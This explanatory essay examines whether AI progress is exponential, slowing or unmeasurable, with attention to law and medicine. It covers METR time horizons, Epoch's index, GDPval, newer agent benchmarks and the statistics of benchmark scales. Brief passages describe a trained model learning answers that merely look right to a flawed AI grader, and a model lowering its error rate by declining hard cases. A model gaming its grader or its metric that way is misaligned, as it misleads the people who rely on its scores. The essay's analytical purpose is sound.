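WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. Epoch warns that the three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Law and medicine contain many such tasks.

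The ECI draws on a wider range of benchmarks than METR's chart. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

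A straight line on the ECI is consistent with exponential progress. Each fixed gain in points adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of answering a given question correctly, so the odds grow exponentially as the index rises steadily. The growth rate varies from question to question, so a hospital can't use the index alone to work out how fast the odds of a correct diagnosis are growing.

Percentage changes in ECI scores also can't confirm the 10 percent claim, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A gain of 14 points on a score of 150 is about 9 percent, which is close to the claim, but if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same improvement would have been 28 percent.

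### Comparing models with professionals

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is closer to professional work than either METR's chart or the ECI. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses and nurse practitioners, but not doctors. Experienced professionals wrote assignments based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed each one. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's version with the human one, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or judged them tied.

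In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 performed best, with graders judging its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which was released four months after GPT-5. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the odds of matching or beating the professional rose nearly fourfold, from 0.63 to 2.4.

This is some of the strongest evidence that fast progress extends beyond code, and 10 percent a year is plainly too low an estimate of that progress. It is weaker evidence that progress continues to be exponential. OpenAI's original paper described performance as improving roughly linearly over time. The results also combine 44 occupations, so gains on lawyers' or nurses' tasks could have been much smaller than the average.

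Pairs of human graders agreed in only 71% of cases, which suggests that many comparisons were close or partly a matter of taste. OpenAI also noted that Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from better presentation, as in the survey of written work.

A share of 70% also doesn't measure how bad the losing answers were. A model's brief might lose because it is slightly less clear, which a lawyer can fix in minutes, or because it cites a repealed statute, which could make the client lose the case if the lawyer relies on it.

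### Mollick's argument

Ethan Mollick, who writes about how people use AI at work, makes a popular version of the case in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026). He counts eight doublings of the horizon on METR's chart, from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 17 hours by April 2026, when METR could no longer measure the best models. He says other studies suggest the horizon might now be 17 weeks or more. In one software test, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a package that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

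Mollick argues that gains this large change how people work. Instead of guiding a chatbot through each step, a person now assigns a whole job to agents and evaluates the result. He had agents research and draw the charts for his essay in minutes instead of hours, and one corrected his arithmetic. In principle, a law firm could have agents do a first review of documents, and a hospital could have them summarize a long medical record.

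Mollick's charts don't measure either profession, however, and he says AI's abilities are still jagged, meaning they vary widely from task to task. AI went from terrible to superhuman at mathematics in 30 months but is still "quite a bad long-form writer". That matters for lawyers, who write long documents. Mollick also says that even where AI is excellent, small gaps create a large need for humans. A single allergy omitted from a medical summary would require a doctor to reread the record.

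Falling prices may matter to law and medicine sooner than the growth in task length. Mollick finds that the cost of a correct answer on a benchmark of hard science questions fell 750-fold, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents. At that price, a hospital could have a model check every prescription several times. Repeated checks would catch mistakes the model makes at random, but not those it makes every time.

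## The case that progress is slowing or has a ceiling

People who doubt that AI will keep improving often say it is "hitting a wall", but they use the phrase for three different claims.

One claim is that each increase in the size of training runs improves models less than the last. In a training run, a developer adjusts a model to fit enormous amounts of text, and can enlarge the run by using more text, more computing power and a larger model. If each improvement costs more than the last, progress slows unless spending rises faster or someone finds another way to improve models.

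A stronger claim is that the current method has a ceiling below expert level. If so, more money would bring models closer to that ceiling but never past it, and doing a senior lawyer's work would require a different kind of AI.

The narrowest claim is that AI keeps improving at mathematics and programming, perhaps exponentially, but that the gains do not carry over to fields such as law and medicine.

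Evidence for one claim may not support another. Gains from larger training runs could shrink while models improve faster than ever, if developers improve them in other ways. Average scores across many benchmarks could also rise for years while models get no better at legal strategy. A hospital might postpone buying a tool if it expects slow progress, but make no plans to buy it if it expects a ceiling.

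### Earlier predictions of a wall

In March 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued in the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, was too unreliable for work where mistakes have serious consequences. He also argued that bigger models would not solve the problem. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored about twice as high on MMLU as GPT-3 had. His complaint about reliability has held up better than the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. Marcus has since concentrated on what the scores mean. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises how carefully METR assembled its software problems but says its publicity claimed far more than the study supports.

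More reports of a slowdown appeared in November 2024, and Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (2025) summarises them. OpenAI employees told The Information that the company's next large model, code-named Orion, did not reliably beat GPT-4 at certain tasks. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. One suggested cause was a shortage of human-written text that developers had not already used. Georgetown Law warned of a third "AI winter", like those of earlier decades when the technology disappointed investors and funding collapsed, unless the industry found ways to improve AI beyond making models bigger.

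OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. By then it had also released o1, a reasoning model improved with reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's analysis dates the shift to faster progress to about that time. The reports may well have been right that larger training runs were giving smaller gains, but AI progress as a whole did not slow down.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and in the debate that followed, Newport argued that progress had stalled. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people were comparing GPT-5 with models only months old. Time horizons had risen steeply in the months before its release, and GDPval scores rose steeply in the months after.

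This history is a good reason to doubt the next claim that AI progress in general has stalled, but it is a poor guide to progress in law and medicine because none of these disputes depended on results from either field.

### Why checkable answers help in training

The best current argument for a limit concerns verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check. It is based on the fact that each round of reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the steps in its successful attempts and less likely to repeat those in its failures.

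The method needs some successful attempts, and a quick check makes it possible to find them. If a model solves a hard problem in only 2% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. A program can mark all 64 in seconds, whereas a lawyer who spent half an hour on each would need 32 hours for one problem, and developers train on thousands of problems.

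A second AI model can replace the lawyer as grader, but its grading errors then affect the training. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones. If 2% of attempts are correct, it would accept those plus another 9.8% that are wrong. About five out of six rewards would therefore go to wrong answers, and the model being trained would learn to produce answers that look right to the grader.

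Tests are also biased towards checkable work. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR says that automatic scoring tends to make its tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for "sensible value judgments". Checkable tasks are therefore easier both to train on and to measure, so benchmark scores could rise steeply without much improvement in the rest of a profession's work.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a more hopeful version of the argument, that progress in a field tends to accelerate once it has a widely used test with verifiable results, as happened in image recognition with the ImageNet benchmark. It lists law among the fields whose tests are still underdeveloped. If this is right, part of the apparent ceiling would disappear with better tests.

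### What lawyers and doctors can check

Both professions contain plenty of work with a definite answer, often within the same assignment as work that has none.

| Field | Work with a checkable result | Work without one |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Whether a cited case exists; whether a quotation is accurate; when a deadline falls | Whether to settle; which argument to lead with; how much risk to accept in a contract |
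| Medicine | Whether a dose is within the safe range; whether a biopsy confirmed the diagnosis | Whether to operate on a frail patient; whether a small benefit justifies the side effects |

Legal tests already use some of these checks. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes a test of 120 legal tasks in which a model scores zero on the whole task if it makes a "material hallucination", meaning it invents something important. A developer could penalise invented cases in training in much the same way.

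Legal strategy is harder to train a model on because nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. A client who settles for $200,000 never learns what a court would have awarded her. A client who loses at trial may still have received good advice, since a case with a 70% chance of success loses 30% of the time. The verdict may also arrive years after the advice, too late for a training process that needs thousands of results.

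Medicine has more checkable answers than law. Hospital records often contain both a patient's first symptoms and the diagnosis that a later test confirmed, so a developer can hide the diagnosis and reward a model for finding it. But doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, and the records contain much less information about the people they sent home. Treatment decisions have the same problem as legal strategy, since a patient who dies after surgery might have died sooner without it. Whether a 10% risk of death is worth taking to walk without pain also depends on what the patient wants. A clinical trial can establish which treatment works better on average, but not whether a particular patient should accept its risks.

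If this argument is right, models should improve quickly at diagnosis and at checking citations, and slowly at advising clients and patients. OpenAI's internal data do not fully fit this pattern, because its agents did worse at coding, the standard example of checkable work, than at communication. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October 2026 the agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but at only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

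The tasks were not equally hard, and a weak message is easier to mistake for a success than a program that crashes. The figures also measure how well models perform, while the argument is mainly about how fast they improve. They do show that a lawyer can't predict which jobs a model will do well just from which ones a program could mark automatically. Newer models have also improved somewhat on METR's judgement tasks, which suggests slow progress rather than none.

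### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Naam compares the time horizons that people project from benchmarks with figures for real work at OpenAI and Google. He uses an 80% success rate, which is closer to what an employer needs than 50%. The projections convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. For the same models, he finds that the projected horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

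The projected horizon for the best models available on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. At that level, a firm could rely on a model to write a short email but not to do the research behind it.

The table is a rough check based on OpenAI's published success rates for tasks in two length ranges. It shows METR's curve fitted to those rates, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

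| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his figure for OpenAI is plausible. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data, because the 80% horizon is far shorter than the tasks in the table. Changing the success rate on the longer tasks by one percentage point shifts the estimate by about four minutes.

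Naam also says that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. The table supports this at 80% success, where the horizon barely grew. The 50% horizon, however, grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. Success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length. As a result, OpenAI's researchers could delegate longer tasks than before but still could not rely on short ones being completed successfully.

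The odds of success on a two-to-four-hour task nearly tripled over those seven months. That makes it hard to argue that progress has stopped, even if performance is far below what the benchmarks suggest.

Some of the change may come from how OpenAI counts successes. OpenAI said in its September post that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that its charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also said that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A Russian news report on the later figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), repeats OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Success would rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learned to avoid hopeless tasks, while the figures would understate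 the improvement if they became more ambitious. The same report says that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly faster than Epoch's own figure of 14.

Google's figure is harder to confirm. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on the model of that name, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated. Both findings fit Naam's general picture, but they concern the speed of research as a whole rather than the length of task a model can finish, so the 9 minutes depends on Naam's own calculation.

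Naam acknowledges several objections, including that the Epoch index may not be the best starting point, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The last objection matters a good deal for an 80% success rate, because even a perfect model would never reach it if a quarter of the tasks researchers assign are impossible as requested.

These companies know AI research better than any other work, and much of it involves code, yet their agents do far worse at it than on tidy software tests. Test scores could also overstate how well AI performs in legal and medical practice. A model that passes a medical exam could fall short of its score in a clinic by a similar margin.

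### Two tests that models mostly fail

Two benchmarks from June 2026 are meant to reproduce the messiness of real work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four business projects, each several weeks long, with 91 tasks in total. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey designed them. The AI model has to search almost 2,000 files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other, and produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation. Graders check the result against a rubric and compare its analysis and presentation with another AI model's.

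The best model at launch, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91. That is a strict standard, but the rubric scores were low too. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

That drop should interest a litigator, whose evidence may be spread over thousands of emails, or a doctor who takes on a patient with a long medical record. But the projects cover data science, product management and corporate strategy, so the 3% does not measure performance on legal or medical tasks.

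*Agents' Last Exam* is broader, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. More than 250 experts helped build them, often by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. An agent gets a computer with the necessary files and professional software, and automatic checks grade its finished work against the expert's own version or a rubric. Sun and colleagues release only about a tenth of the tasks, to keep the rest out of training data.

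The best system tested in *Agents' Last Exam* was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. It scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established test of command-line work, but below 50% on the easiest tier of *Agents' Last Exam* and below 10% on the hardest. On average, the mainstream agents fully completed under 1% of the hardest tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports a success rate of about one in four for the whole test. Sun told an interviewer that his team built the test to examine predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

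These results support the claim that AI is far from expert level at long professional projects. They lend less support to the argument from verifiable tasks, because Sun and colleagues accepted only tasks with a checkable result. They would reject "design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because it gives a program no definite target to check. The agents failed at tasks that a program can mark, so much of the difficulty must come from length, unfamiliar software and scattered information, all of which developers can train models on.

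### Why a low score is not a slowdown

Calculating a rate of progress requires at least two scores on the same test. A low score on a new test doesn't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, particularly when the test's makers chose tasks that existing models fail. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how researchers keep replacing the tests that models have mastered with harder ones. Someone who looked only at the newest test each year would therefore always see models struggling.

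Low scores on earlier benchmarks often rose quickly, as they did on SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Neither tests professional work with hundreds of files, so their gains don't show how fast AA-Briefcase scores will rise. But given those gains, a 3% score on AA-Briefcase is weak evidence that scores won't rise.

Results on AA-Briefcase have already improved somewhat. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a revised version, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has a rating of 1653, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, has a rating of 1811. The ratings use Elo, a scale from chess on which a 158-point gap normally means that the stronger player would win about 71% of the time. An Elo rating has no maximum and does not convert into a share of tasks completed, so these ratings do not show whether the 3% has become 5% or 30%.

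METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025, which also counts against a general slowdown. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. This weakens the argument that progress is slowing because of the limits of larger training runs.

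Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the finding applies to the kinds of tasks that are easy to measure, and that Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but grants that the public models alone could also be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, which would still not be a ceiling.

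Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that anyone who predicts a trend will stop bears the burden of proof. They should either model the trend's causes, such as the growth of data centres, or accept Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a good while longer. The essay uses a version of this law to estimate a 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years. The simplest form of the law gives 2 ÷ (7 + 2), or 22%, for a trend that is seven years old.

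This is a fair challenge for AI in general, but for law and medicine the sceptics do offer a cause, the shortage of checkable answers. Lindy's law also can't be applied to a legal or medical trend until someone has shown that the trend exists.

### What would count as a wall in law or medicine

Convincing evidence of a ceiling would be the best AI score staying flat over several generations of new models, on a test with the same tasks and grading standard throughout. The test would also need room for improvement, which its makers could confirm by showing that experienced professionals score clearly higher than the models under the same conditions.

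A test of whether law is following the general trend would also need enough tasks and enough time. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a legal test with 250 tasks. If the odds of success grew by 45% a year, as in the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the score would reach about 59% after one year and 68% after two. Chance could shift the difference between two such scores by about 9 points either way, so it would take two years without improvement, rather than one, to provide strong evidence that law was not following the trend.

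If legal scores stopped rising while the same models kept improving at mathematics and code, the problem would lie in law or in how developers train models for it. If scores stopped rising in every field, the cause would be more general. To establish that the cause was a ceiling rather than a lack of effort, developers would also have to train models on large amounts of expert-graded legal work and still see no improvement.

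Medicine offers a cleaner test of the argument from verifiable tasks, because the same patients can supply both questions with verifiable answers and questions that require judgment. Researchers could score a model's diagnoses against later biopsies and ask a panel of specialists to judge its treatment plans without knowing who wrote them. The results would strongly support the argument if diagnosis improved for two years while the treatment plans did not, but would cast doubt on it if both improved at a similar rate. The panel should also judge plans by other specialists, since doctors disagree about treatment and would not all approve of even an excellent plan. A model that levelled off at the specialists' own score would have reached the limit of the grading, so the plateau would not be evidence of a ceiling below expert level.

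## The case that test scores cannot show a rate

People who see steady, exponential or slowing progress all rely on test scores to measure it. A fourth group accepts that the scores show newer models are better than older ones, but denies that they show how much better, which anyone would need to know to calculate a rate.

### Better, and by how much

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. A league table of hospitals shows which came first, second and third, but the gap between first and second could be tiny and the gap between second and third enormous. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as money and length do. Percentage comparisons make sense only on a ratio scale, so a day of 20 degrees is not "100 percent hotter" than a day of 10.

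Anyone who claims that AI improved more this year than last year is comparing the sizes of two gains, which requires at least an interval scale. Saying that AI became 10 percent better requires a ratio scale.

Test scores count right answers from zero, so 60 is twice as many as 30, but a score of 60 doesn't necessarily show twice as much legal skill, which is what a law firm wants to know about. Suppose two trainees take a 20-question test on contract law, and the first gets 12 right and the second gets 10, a lead of 20 percent. If the examiner had added ten easy questions that both could answer, the scores would have been 22 and 20, and the first trainee's lead would have been 10 percent, although neither would have known any more law. She comes first on both tests, but the size of her lead depends on which questions the examiner included.

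### Two charts of the same models

The same difficulty affects the best-known charts of AI progress. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference of 19 percent. On METR's tests, the time horizon rose 45-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5. The best ECI scores since late 2024 lie along a shallow straight line, while METR's chart, with hours on the vertical axis, bends steeply upwards. Someone who saw only one of these charts would expect either gradual change or upheaval, depending on which one they saw.

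Critics of these charts argue that they are one picture drawn on two different axes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide good evidence for this. They developed the statistical method behind the ECI, compared its ability scores with METR's results, and found an approximate relationship:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

GPT-4's ability score of 1.60 converts to a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 converts to about 3 hours. Each equal step up the ability scale multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so a straight line on one chart becomes an exponential curve on the other. The formula accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so the fit is imperfect but close enough that the two charts are poor evidence that AI is improving at two different speeds.

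Measuring capability in hours leads to a strange conclusion. According to Lee, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. By that measure, AI advanced as much in those two months as it had from the first computers to GPT-5.2.

Measuring tasks in hours may also exaggerate differences in ability. An experienced property lawyer might find the notice period in a lease in two minutes while a first-year student needs an hour, but few people would call the lawyer 30 times as able. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, exponential growth in AI's time horizon could reflect a steady rise in the difficulty of the tasks it can complete.

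But many lawyers bill by the hour, so someone interested in the value of the work could reasonably prefer to count hours, and the data fit both descriptions.

### What three MMLU scores show

The choice of axis matters just as much on a single benchmark. MMLU includes professional law and professional medicine among its subjects. Its best-known scores were 86.4% in 2023, 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025, though Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

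| Unit | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Growth of the score | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Fall in the error rate | 17% | 13% |
| Growth of the odds | 24% | 17% |
| Fall in avoidable errors | 35% | 35% |

Progress appears to stall in the first two rows and is substantial but slowing in the next two. The last row counts only the errors a better model could still avoid, because faulty questions keep the highest realistic score near 93%. By that measure, progress was fast and almost perfectly steady.

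This apparent steadiness, however, depends on the assumed highest realistic score. If that score were 94%, avoidable errors would have fallen by 30% and then 28%, a slight slowdown. If it were 92%, they would have fallen by 41% and then 45%, a speedup. Three scores from one company's models are not enough to tell which description is right, and more scores would not help much while the highest realistic score is uncertain by a point or two.

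The overall score also averages over subjects in which models may improve at different speeds. Even within one subject, the measured improvement can depend on how the test is run. OpenAI tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on MMLU's medical genetics questions. Without worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo scored 93% and GPT-4o scored 96%, so the error rate fell by more than two fifths. With five examples, both models scored 95%.

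### The reply from item response theory

The main reply to this argument is that education researchers solved much of the problem long ago. Pupils' scores on different exams are not directly comparable, because one exam may be harder. Item response theory estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, based on which pupils answered which questions correctly.

The version most relevant here has two parameters for each question or test:

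chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*ability* − *difficulty*)))

When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more able model is expected to score above 50% and a less able one below. The other parameter, *a*, is the test's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two equally difficult benchmarks, the coding test WeirdML (discrimination 0.08) and the puzzle test ARC-AGI (discrimination 0.21). As a model's ability rises from 140 to 150 on Epoch's scale, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The gain on ARC-AGI is more than twice as large, although the underlying improvement is the same. Unlike raw scores, item response theory can correct for this.

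It can also connect tests that cover different ranges of ability, as long as some models have taken both. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder test. Suppose for simplicity that both tests have a discrimination of 1. The 78% score then puts the model 1.27 units above the first test's difficulty, and the 19% score puts it 1.45 units below the second's. FrontierMath is therefore 2.72 units harder.

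A later model might take only FrontierMath and score 50%. Its ability would then equal FrontierMath's difficulty, which is 2.72 units above that of the practice problems, so the formula predicts a score of about 94% on those problems. Researchers can extend this chain from an old test that every new model passes to a new one that every old model fails.

### How Epoch builds its index

Ho and colleagues applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, including MMLU. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit those scores. The calculation didn't use release dates, but newer models still had higher estimated abilities, and the best models improved along a roughly straight line.

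Traditional item response theory uses answers to individual questions. Developers often don't publish those answers, so Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark's average score as a single result. The estimates still predicted scores fairly well, accounting for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

Some of the misses followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A single ability score hides such differences, which would matter to a hospital that needs a model to read scans.

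The method's designers can choose where to put zero and how large to make the unit, because neither choice changes the predicted scores. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would keep the gaps between them the same, and so the predictions too. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Halving every ability and difficulty and doubling every discrimination would change the size of the unit but not the predictions. For its public index, Epoch AI fixes both the zero and the unit through the scores it assigns to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

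These choices determine any percentage that someone calculates from the scores:

| Scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores from Ho and colleagues | 1.81 | 2.65 | 46% |
| The same scores with 1 subtracted from each | 0.81 | 1.65 | 104% |
| Epoch's public index | 130 | 150 | 15% |

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that "absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves". Comparing two gains is safer, because changing the scale's zero point or unit affects both equally. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast on any version of the scale. But in simulated data with constant progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so they recommend combining it with other evidence.

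### Whether equal steps are really equal

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Critics reply that the formula creates this equality. On a test with a discrimination of 1, a rise in score from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of ability, as does a rise from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%. Researchers could stretch the upper part of the ability scale, reshape the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. They rule this out only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape.

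This objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the claim. No reasonable choice of curve would put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5 or make the gap between them look trivial. A claim that progress was 10 percent this year and 12 percent last year is much more vulnerable, because a slightly different curve could reverse which year had more progress.

A more serious concern is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmark makers choose tasks that separate the best current systems. Many recent tests focus on mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, the same skills developers have trained recent models in. Part of the acceleration since 2024 could therefore come from measuring more of what the newest models are good at. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

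The selection matters even more for law and medicine, because none of the 38 benchmarks is a dedicated test of either profession and most of the information in the index comes from other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions for software, mathematics and cybersecurity, but none for law or medicine. A legal version built the same way could show which models are unusually good at law for their general ability, but not whether AI was improving more slowly at law than in general, because Epoch rescales these versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

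### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR avoids an arbitrary unit by measuring a model's ability by how long tasks take people. Its scale is much easier to understand than the ECI's, but it depends on whether the time a task takes a person is a good guide to how hard the task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines this using METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks.

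METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption. They used item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for the models, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve was close to METR's straight line for most task lengths, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that took a person half an hour was barely harder for AI than one that took a few minutes.

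Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Two models from early 2024 may illustrate this. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of just under 4 minutes and GPT-4o had one of just over 9, but their ECI scores were only 2 points apart. When Epoch launched the index, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 points, which would put the two models about 6 points apart. The scores are too uncertain for this to prove much, but a smaller gap is what we would expect if the horizon is easier to raise in this range.

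To check their curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some groups of related tasks and predicted the results on the others. The curve did better than METR's straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the two methods gave nearly the same answer for the strongest models. The study therefore changes the early part of METR's chart more than the recent part, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

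They also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the length of task a model can do.

They also found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If each attempt had been an independent draw with the odds that METR's curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60%. This suggests that a model with a predicted 50% success rate on one-hour tasks can reliably do some of them and reliably fails others. If a lawyer's AI tool fails at a task, running it again will probably not fix the problem.

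Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes people was a good guide to its difficulty across METR's software tasks as a whole, but this may not be true of other kinds of work. METR found little connection between the two in video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues found only a weak one in written work. A 200-page lease takes longer to read than a one-page will, but an ambiguous word in the will may be harder for a model than anything in the lease. Anyone who wants to use time horizons for legal or medical work would first need to test many models on such tasks and check that the tasks that take people longer are harder for the models.

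### Units with a meaning outside the test

A firm or hospital can avoid much of this argument by measuring something narrower than AI's overall capability. It can count mistakes, ask experts which work they prefer, or measure the time and money AI saves. Each of these measures has a true zero, so a 10 percent change has a definite meaning.

An error rate is the most direct of these for work with a right answer. If a model used to suggest 20 wrong doses per thousand prescriptions and now suggests 18, it makes 10 percent fewer mistakes. But the rate treats all mistakes alike, and one tenfold overdose can matter more than a dozen harmless rounding errors. The rate also depends on the mix of cases. A model can lower it by declining the difficult prescriptions, which leaves doctors with the same hard work.

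When a task has no single right answer, experts can compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, as they did in GDPval. If they prefer the model's referral letter in 60 of 100 comparisons, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. Doubling those odds to 3 to 1, or 75 wins in 100, would not mean the letters were twice as good, since a slightly clearer layout might be enough to win most comparisons. The result also depends on whose work the model is compared with. A model that beats a trainee's memos 75% of the time might beat a partner's only 30% of the time, so a firm that switched from trainees' memos to partners' would see a steep decline even though the model had not changed. Experts can also prefer one letter over another when neither is safe to send.

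Time and cost affect a budget most directly. Suppose a lawyer takes 4 hours to write a memo, but only 1.5 hours to check and correct one that AI drafts. She saves 2.5 hours, or about 63 percent. If next year's model reduces the checking and correcting to 1.2 hours, the time per memo falls by 20 percent, the number of memos she can finish in an hour rises by 25 percent, and the time saved per memo grows by 12 percent. All three figures are correct, so even with time and cost, anyone who claims that AI is "10 percent better" has to specify which quantity changed.

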